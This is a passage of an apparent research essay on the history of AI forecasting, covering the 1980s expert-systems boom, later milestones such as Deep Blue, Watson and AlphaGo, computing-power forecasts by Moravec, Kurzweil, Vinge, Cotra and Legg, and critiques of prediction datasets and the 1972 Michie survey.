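No single rule in R1 contained a plan for the whole computer. After each rule fired, about three others on average could have fired next, and a typical configuration took about 800 steps. A program that guessed among three options at each step would face more than 10^380 possible sequences. R1 rarely had to guess, because its rules had such specific conditions that almost every step they allowed was correct. It tried alternatives only when ordering the boards on one of the computer's data channels. This detailed knowledge solved the problem of exponential search only for configuring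 VAX computers.

### What the systems achieved

In late 1979, six experts tested R1 on 50 orders, spending one to two hours checking each result. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules responsible, R1 configured all the orders correctly, using an average of two and a half minutes of computing time per order.

DEC had already failed three times to automate this job. In *Expert Systems*, a review of several industrial projects, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) attribute these failures partly to ordinary programming methods, which embedded the knowledge in the code and made it hard to change. DEC almost cancelled R1 three times as well, because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an instant expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. After more than 50 person-years of further work, R1, which DEC called XCON, was configuring over 97% of orders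 for VAX-11 computers. By 1986 it was saving an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook.

Other companies followed. The same textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, reports that DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. That is roughly $100,000 per system in use, so most of them must have done fairly small jobs. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, although these figures also include robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares this boom with the current one, gives typical estimates of about $1 billion for investment in 1985.

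Clear successes on the scale of XCON were rare, at least in the early years. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, an audience member complained that XCON was "fast becoming ancient history" and asked for other examples. McDermott named several, but apart from a few at DEC, he could not say how much anyone used them or how much money they saved.

### The national programmes

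Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was an attempt to overtake Western computing. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran it with Japanese computer companies. They planned machines that would use many processors at once and draw conclusions by formal logic. According to Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, they also wanted software that would work out what a user wanted and then do it. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, described the project's purpose more modestly in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) as providing basic technologies for future information processing, including translation. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) reports that over ten years the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

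In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper attributed this to the industry having changed direction since 1982 while the project kept to its original course. The government offered the software free to anyone. The project's main benefit may have been training hundreds or even thousands of engineers.

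The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), judged the project's economic impact so far to be "probably close to zero". He thought this was the wrong test for basic research and expected the long-term impact to be large. He praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for its speed gains from parallel processing.

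The Japanese announcement worried American companies and the US government. A group of companies set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that worked on chip design and user interfaces as well as AI. Its best-known AI project, Cyc, continued after the consortium closed.

The Defense Department responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It promised intelligent military systems, including tanks that could find their own way. It also resumed work on understanding continuous speech, which DARPA, the department's research agency, had attempted in the early 1970s and then largely abandoned. The initiative produced experimental vehicles that could follow roads, but nothing close to a self-driving tank. According to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, the initiative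 cancelled new spending on AI in 1988.

Britain's Alvey programme restored the support for AI that the government had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. It covered chips and software as well as AI, and had a budget of about £350 million over five years, a little more than half of it from the government. It brought companies and universities together on research but did little to revive the British computer industry.

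### Why the boom ended

The first difficulty was getting rules out of specialists. People often cannot describe how they make decisions, so Bobrow and colleagues advised developers to watch experts solve real cases instead of asking them to explain their methods. Even then, the expert might not be typical. The oil-services company Schlumberger built a program, the Dipmeter Advisor, to work out the geology around an oil well from measurements of how the rock layers tilted. Late in the project, the team discovered that the expert whose knowledge they had used worked very differently from many others in the field. At Xerox, a team building a program to help design paper-handling parts for copiers wrote more than 20 closely typed pages of design knowledge, with over 100 pages of appendices, before writing any code.

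This expense also undermined companies such as Teknowledge and Intellicorp, which sold "shells" for building expert systems. A shell was an inference engine without any rules. Senator explains that customers wanted complete systems for their own industries, because acquiring the knowledge was the main cost and a shell did not reduce it.

A finished system was also brittle, becoming unreliable when a case fell at the edge of its rules or outside them. MYCIN, a medical program, had rules that connected symptoms with diseases but no model of how a disease causes symptoms, so it had no general principles to apply to an unfamiliar case. Bobrow and colleagues warned that the rules in such systems often did not specify their own limits, so a program might not detect that a case was beyond it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that broadening the rules had been "frustratingly difficult".

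Developers could avoid some of these problems by choosing narrow tasks. Bobrow and colleagues recommended tasks that would take an expert an hour or two, because shorter ones were seldom worth automating and longer ones usually required too much knowledge. The group advised against tasks that depended on complicated spatial reasoning or on understanding English or people's intentions, and called common sense a "tar pit". This advice ruled out most professional work. Senator points out that even a good diagnostic program saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is only a small part of their work.

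Maintenance was a further expense, and Polit thought it was probably the largest. XCON arrived at DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. The engineers who took it over did not know the language it was written in, and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. DEC then set up a fourteen-week training course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The system grew to 2,500 rules within about four years and 3,500 by 1986. Roughly half the added rules refined what XCON already did. Most of the others dealt with new types of computer, and the rest gave it new tasks, such as laying out cables. Within seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language to make changes easier.

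XCON was still worth the expense, because DEC sold many complicated machines and mistakes in orders were costly. A company with a smaller problem would have had the same kinds of cost with much less to gain, so DEC's savings were a poor guide to what other companies could expect.

The hardware business collapsed for a different reason. Most AI programmers used the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated sold expensive computers designed to run it. Cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers and soon overtook them. *AI winter* dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987. Expert systems could run on ordinary computers, so the collapse was not in itself a failure of expert systems. DEC had already rewritten the software underlying XCON in another language because the Lisp version was too slow.

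Companies and research agencies nevertheless came to see expert systems as a failed technology, and investment and research funding fell. The methods survived in less visible forms. Database companies such as Oracle, for example, built rule processing into their ordinary products.

### Whether the boom was about human-level machines

Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but leans toward the view that the excitement of the early 1980s was about useful, narrow software. One of his examples is *Fortune* magazine. A 1982 article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the industrial revolution and asking whether researchers were close to a breakthrough, but the rest described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told the magazine he worried that "romantic expectations" would lead to another great disappointment. In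 1984 the same journalist reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper.

Better evidence comes from a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting, where researchers were talking mainly to each other. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives a transcript. The moderator was Drew McDermott of Yale, not the John McDermott who developed R1 and also sat on the panel. He described a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative and the Fifth Generation had both failed, every start-up had collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the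 public to prevent it.

The speakers disagreed about the danger to funding. Schank expected large companies to set up AI groups with poorly trained staff, become disappointed and complain to senior people at the Defense Department. John McDermott thought people with mistaken expectations would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the companies but expected government funding to continue, and said the chances of another cut like the one to speech research were "nil". New AI spending was cancelled four years later.

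None of them disputed that the field was far from human-level intelligence. John McDermott thought everyone in the room understood how little progress AI had made and how far it had to go. Schank said that researchers were "nowhere near the solution". Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could do what he was promising within ten years, and he now thought that fifty might not be enough. *AI winter* also credits Minsky with a warning at this meeting, but the transcript does not name him as a speaker.

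People outside the field sometimes expected much more. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that these programs already contained everything a person knew. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained of a strong belief in the "omnipotence of simple architectures" and said that AI researchers themselves had been talking about cloning the human mind only about five years earlier.

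Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, warns that insiders and developers wrote most histories of AI. That is a good reason to distrust researchers' memories of having been cautious. The panel and the *Fortune* articles are less open to this objection, because they record what researchers said before the boom collapsed.

Muehlhauser also relies on a collection of published forecasts, which contains only three predictions of human-level machine intelligence, or something like it, made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched estimates for the human brain, and had little to do with expert systems. But Muehlhauser found several forecasts missing from the collection, and he knew of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005. The small number of predictions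 fits his interpretation but would not be enough to establish it.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book about the Japanese project is the first evidence for the other side. Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, was a leading researcher with working programs. The book presented the Fifth Generation as a plan for intelligent computers that would make knowledge the main source of national wealth, and urged the United States to respond. This forecast of great economic change is closer to a prediction of transformative AI than of human-level machine intelligence.

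The Japanese planners were ambitious too, but probably less so than their reputation suggests. In *Report*, Ehud Shapiro (1992) quotes his own earlier description of their goal as developing hardware and software for the main computer applications of the next decade. Bibel thought the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Fuchi told the *New York Times* in 1992 that critics were attacking the project for failing to achieve "such grand goals", so the misunderstanding was hard to correct. Even the grand version of the goals described computers that could reason and use ordinary language, and included no date for matching human abilities in general.

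Cyc is the most difficult case. Douglas Lenat started it at MCC in 1984 to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked, by having people write down an enormous number of everyday facts and rules. He expected that after about a decade, the program would know enough to learn much of the rest by reading. Success could have led to something like human-level intelligence within twenty years. The program did not reach that stage on his schedule. But Cyc was still a plan, and Lenat argued for it because existing expert systems were too brittle. He did not cite a working system as evidence that general intelligence was close.

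The expert-systems boom therefore does not meet the definition of an alarm. It had leading researchers and working programs, but few of those researchers said the programs showed that human-level machine intelligence was twenty years away or less, and several prominent ones publicly said the opposite. Counting the boom as a false alarm would raise the estimated rate, but it would require a looser definition that also covers predictions of sweeping economic change from narrow software. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book would be the best evidence for including it.

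## Predictions and breakthroughs from 1988 to 2022

Between the end of the expert-systems boom and 2022, AI had several famous successes, and some equally famous promises about it failed. Most of the promises concerned one product or one occupation, so they do not count as alarms. A few writers predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence, but they relied much more on trends in computing power than on what AI programs could do.

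### Chess, quiz shows and Go

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its 256 specialised chips examined 200 million positions a second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) says Kasparov reported an "alien intelligence" in its play and worried that people were secretly helping it. Its engineers said it had no intelligence, only great speed, a database of openings and endings, and scoring rules they had tuned with grandmasters' help.

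Moravec took the close match between Deep Blue and Kasparov as support for his earlier estimate that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). For chess, Deep Blue had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power, he could have chosen one third instead. The match did not lead him to bring forward his date for human-level machines.

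IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one in many ways and responded if its confidence was high enough. It also made odd mistakes, such as answering "Toronto" in a category about US cities. IBM then promoted Watson as an adviser to doctors. In 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hoped Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. These failed hopes were for a product rather than for machine intelligence in general, and IBM's current Watson products rely on language models, a different technology.

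Go was harder for computers than chess because it has many more possible moves and no simple way to score a position. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best, by four games to one in March 2016. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and searched ahead to check them. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in a podcast interview that AlphaGo rated its most famous move as unlikely but plausible, and found by searching that it was very good (Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, 2023).

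Legg said AlphaGo had changed some people's minds about AI, but no leading researcher seems to have put a date on human-level machine intelligence because of it. AlphaGo played only Go, so it fell short of the standard Legg had set in 2011, when he said human-level machines would be getting close once a program could learn a very wide range of games and transfer its understanding from one to another.

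### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an AI Forecast Ledger website that scores public predictions, lists this one as missed. American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025.

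Software did become good at some of the work, such as spotting signs of stroke on brain scans. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and handle unusual cases, so the difficulty was the same as with the medical expert systems of the 1980s. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

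There were more promises about driverless cars. By 2015 Google's test cars had driven themselves more than a million miles, nearly always with a person ready to take over. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said the same year that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Ford and Musk missed all three deadlines. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

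Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it carried paying passengers in several American cities. The technology works, but it spread much more slowly than the companies had promised. Moravec wrote in 1998 that robots could drive across the country, so an impressive demonstration came more than twenty years before a commercial service. Most of a long drive is easy, and the developers spent much of that time on the rare situations where a mistake could kill someone.

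Hinton was a leading researcher with working systems and a short deadline, so his remark meets every condition for an alarm except the most important one, a prediction of human-level machine intelligence. He was predicting the end of one occupation, and as late as 2022 he still thought human-level machines were decades away. The carmakers were also talking only about driving. Their failures are good evidence that companies and researchers underestimate the work needed to turn a demonstration into a dependable product, but little evidence of how often researchers wrongly announce human-level machine intelligence.

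### Forecasts from computing power

Moravec did forecast human-level machines. His method was to compare a part of the nervous system that scientists understood well with computer programs that did the same job:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
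3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. Extending the long fall in the price of computing gives the date at which a $1,000 machine reaches that speed, which he put before 2030.

The weakest step is the third, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his estimates changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he was saying twenty years, if the government spent as much on it as on weapons laboratories. Neither effort took place. In the mid-1980s he based his estimate on the price of ordinary computers instead, and arrived at 2020 or 2030. His estimate of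 the power required later rose tenfold, but the price of computing fell faster than he had expected, so his date stayed at about 2030.

The hardware forecast has roughly come true. In 2025 Nvidia launched a $1,999 graphics card (about $1,000 in 1998 money) that does about 100 trillion calculations a second. The match is loose, because a graphics card is fast only at certain kinds of calculation. Moravec expected intelligent machines to take longer than the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, so that prediction is still open.

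Moravec also blamed the failures of earlier decades on slow computers. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI researcher's machine stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups had to share the money. He considered 1 MIPS barely enough for the mind of an insect. His supervisor, John McCarthy, had thought that existing computers were fast enough and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. If Moravec was right, the founders' predictions could not have come true on the machines they had, whatever programs they wrote.

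In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied largely on the same trend. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether from computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years. To avoid a date that moved forward every year, he said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to the same period in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

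The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that computing power had grown exponentially since electromechanical machines, long before the microchip. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019 and that machines would reach human level by 2029. His estimate of the brain's power was about 200 times Moravec's, and $1,000 computers in 2019 fell short of it by a factor of more than a hundred. His 2029 prediction is still open, as is his prediction that what he and Vinge called the singularity would arrive in 2045. The archived Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* explains that this is when the computing power of all machines would exceed that of all human brains. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) reports that the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men "at the very edge (or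 even beyond) the visionary fringe".

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, is the most careful forecast of this kind. Moravec had estimated the speed needed to run a human-level machine, but Cotra estimated the total number of calculations needed to train one, which can take far more computing. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 calculations, which would take Moravec's $1,000 computer roughly thirty years. Cotra estimated the amount required by weighting several biological yardsticks, including the computing done by a human brain and by all of evolution. She then projected when someone could afford that much training, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her central estimate for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to 2040.

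Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She expected the effective computing available for training, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly what her forecast required, would take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Her own date was later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow.

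Most of Cotra's error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year when she had assumed around 30%. She had relied mainly on one study of how quickly the computing needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The analyst John Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030.

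A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten article offered another explanation: social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and Cotra would have adjusted something else to reach it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that hers was the only suitable study available at the time and that the other parts of the model had held up well. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update changed several other assumptions, so she could have reached an earlier date. Nobody can settle this from the outside, but forecasts can be too late because the forecaster wants to seem sensible, as well as too early because of enthusiasm.

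### Shane Legg's forecast of 2028

Legg has kept almost the same date for about 25 years. He told TIME in 2023 that he arrived at it while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. He expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially, which would steadily raise the value of algorithms that could use both, so researchers would probably find some. During the 2020s it would become possible to train a program on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can.

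In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his average, and he was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His central date stayed at 2028, but he was less certain about the later years.

Commenting on Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected that other well-informed people disagreed and that Legg needed to explain why before claiming 90% confidence. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. In 2022 he recalled on DeepMind's podcast that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field had regarded AGI as "lunatic fringe" and would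 roll their eyes and walk away.

His intermediate predictions were good but slightly early. He expected a supercomputer capable of 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, and the first officially reached that speed in 2022. In 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be a "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play video games and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

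Legg has since distinguished "minimal AGI" from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and that he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he put the chance of minimal AGI arriving before 2028, just over a year away, at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Even if it arrives on time, it may fall short of human-level machine intelligence as defined here, because nearly all intellectual work includes much that most people cannot do.

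In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, but the first dispute has been over premature claims of its arrival. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that in September Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said AGI was here, without defining it. Legg's own test is stricter. A system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then search for months without finding a weakness. Such a test should make it possible to judge whether his prediction was right.

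His 2009 forecast was not an alarm. Its date, 2028, was less than twenty years away, but he argued from trends and neuroscience, and few leading researchers agreed with him. By 2023 he was pointing to language models as systems with "some degree of understanding", which does fit the definition of an alarm.

Several of these forecasts name dates near 2030, but they are not independent. Vinge used Moravec's figures, Legg took his central idea from Kurzweil, and all four men extended the same trend. If human-level machines arrive by 2030, that should count as one success for the trend, not four.

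### Faster than expected

While the promises about cars and radiologists were failing, language models were improving faster than most specialists expected. Earlier models usually did one job, such as translation, and did poorly at others. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Burden and colleagues call the newer models "surprisingly general".

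The clearest measurement comes from forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. The best model then scored about 7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50%. Most were skilled forecasters rather than AI specialists, but the wider trend surprised specialists too. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, both thought Legg's date was "pretty crazy", according to an interview in TIME. In 2023 they changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years.

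Hinton therefore expected deep learning to overtake radiologists too soon and general abilities to arrive too late. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls that in 2015 he similarly took driverless cars seriously, because companies were already testing them, but dismissed the idea of AI that could outsmart people. He now trusts the people who were worried about AI then, though he admits that this kind of speculation has also gone badly wrong. He works for the organisation that funded Cotra's report, and he chose his examples because they had turned out well, so his essay is no substitute for a count of everyone's predictions.

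### The cases sorted

None of the cases from 1988 to 2022 is a clear false alarm. The failed predictions were about products, occupations or hardware, and the final dates for the predictions of human-level machines have not passed. A separate question is whether the deep-learning years can count for or against the false-alarm rate before those dates pass.

| Case | What people predicted | Position in December 2026 | Is it an alarm? |
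|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 2011 | $10 billion a year by about 2024 | Failed | No, one product |
| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Failed | No, one occupation |
| Driverless cars, 2015 to 2020 | Widespread use between about 2017 and 2021 | Failed; limited services now run | No, one task |
| Kurzweil on hardware, 1999 | Brain-level power for $1,000 by 2019 | Failed | No, hardware only |
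| Moravec on hardware, 1998 | Brain-level power for $1,000 before 2030 | Roughly fulfilled | No, hardware only |
| Moravec on robots | Machines starting to rival people by 2050 | Open | No, too far ahead |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open | No, based on hardware trends |
| Kurzweil on AI, 1999 | Human level by 2029 | Open | No, too far ahead |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | Transformative AI around 2050, then 2040 | Open, but probably too late | No, a projection by an analyst |
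| Legg, 2009 onwards | Even odds of AGI by 2028; in November 2026, 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 | Open | Not in 2009; yes by 2023 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | No new date for human-level machines | Nothing to score | No |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | No date for human-level machines | Nothing to score | No |

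## What collections of predictions and expert surveys show

People remember predictions that were bold or badly wrong, so famous quotations make researchers look more confident than they were. To get a fairer picture, some analysts have collected every dated prediction they could find, and others have asked large groups of experts the same questions. The surveys are better evidence than the collections, although the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

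### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known collection belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two contractors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the dates.

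The predictors had expressed themselves in many different ways, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year:

- For a range of years, he took the midpoint.
- If someone named a year with even odds, he took that year.
- For a set of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone gave a date only for a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used it without adjustment.

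Some phrases required a judgement, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range that starts now or a deadline. AI Impacts, a group that researches when advanced AI might arrive, later revised the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that treating "within" as a range could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same.

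Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The data did not support the first, that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. The data gave more support to the second, that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, close enough to be interesting but too far off to embarrass the predictor. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, but gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

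Research on expertise would lead us to expect wide disagreement. Experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about the arrival of human-level machines. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that progress through hard work was much easier to predict than progress through new ideas. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as one example of an unpredictable advance.

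### Errors in the analysis

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, resulted from a spreadsheet mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that their collection did not record who was an expert. They had used a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the predictor gave or cited an expert opinion without further argument. As a result, the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and MIRI attached a warning to the paper in 2017.

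Armstrong then divided the predictors by occupation and found that people working on artificial general intelligence placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The first group may have known more about the subject, or optimism may have drawn them to it. The samples were too small to conclude much more.

A second argument in Armstrong and Sotala's paper also fails. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the fifteen that had already proved wrong, because those fifteen had much the same mix of short and long timelines as the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine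 predictions have failed, and three of those six are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Short predictions fail first, so the failed predictions should have shorter timelines than the rest. If they do not, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed machine intelligence about equally far in the future. People may be choosing a comfortable distance and ignoring the evidence, but predicting the same distance each time can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks the chance of a breakthrough is 3.4% every year will always give even odds of one within twenty years, until something changes that estimate.

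### Why the collection cannot supply a base rate

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results, statements that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and it added a few missing predictions. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's coding. When AI Impacts instead recorded when each person thought AI would become more likely than not, the median was 2037.

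The revised collection does support the idea that the founders were unusually optimistic. The median prediction in the whole collection was thirty years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were for sooner than that. If predictions had not changed over time, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one in 64. AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. People with surprising opinions are probably more likely to publish them.

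Muehlhauser also found a problem with the sources, because 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%, came from just three. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors worked for an organisation that one of the futurists had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that the same organisation had created. Contractors who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

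It is almost impossible to calculate a base rate from the collection. The 18 futurists read and argued with each other, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 18 independent opinions would be. Kruel conducted the 23 interviews at about the same time, so a graph of predictions by year would show a surge in 2011 because of the interviews, not because of events in AI. The collection also leaves out sceptics who never published a date, so it can show that somebody predicted machine intelligence in a given year, but not what share of researchers agreed.

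### The survey of 1972

Surveys can measure that share. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computer system with the intelligence of an adult. Michie printed the results as a graph, and *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the numbers:

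| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% |

The answers total 63, so four people apparently skipped the question. Muehlhauser, who used another publication of the same results, gives the last figure as 42%.

In Michie's 1972 survey, only 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years, and the median answer was fifty years. This contradicts the usual story that early researchers were all wildly optimistic, at least for 1972. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that fifty years was a longer wait than in almost every later survey up to 2015, most of which gave thirty to forty years. Part of the difference may come from the answer choices, which included nothing between twenty and fifty years, so anyone who expected 35 had to round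 up or down.

The typical respondent in 1972 expected a human-level machine in fifty years, which meant 2022. If one arrives around 2030, that prediction will have been about eight years too early, which would be very good for such a long-range forecast.

The poll is limited as evidence of what researchers expected in the field's founding years, because by 1972 they had seen machine translation fail and the perceptron fall out of favour. Nobody ran a similar poll in 1960, when Simon predicted that machines would match any human worker within twenty years, and more of his colleagues might have agreed with him then. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also says that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself.

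A quarter of the specialists is enough for an alarm as defined here, because the definition requires leading researchers but not a majority. If it required a majority, 1972 would not count. Later evidence also shows that researchers did not keep predicting success in twenty years. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* reports that 82% of those who answered a poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop said human-level AI would take more than fifty years or never arrive. Many of the respondents were probably not AI specialists.

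### Surveys since 2016

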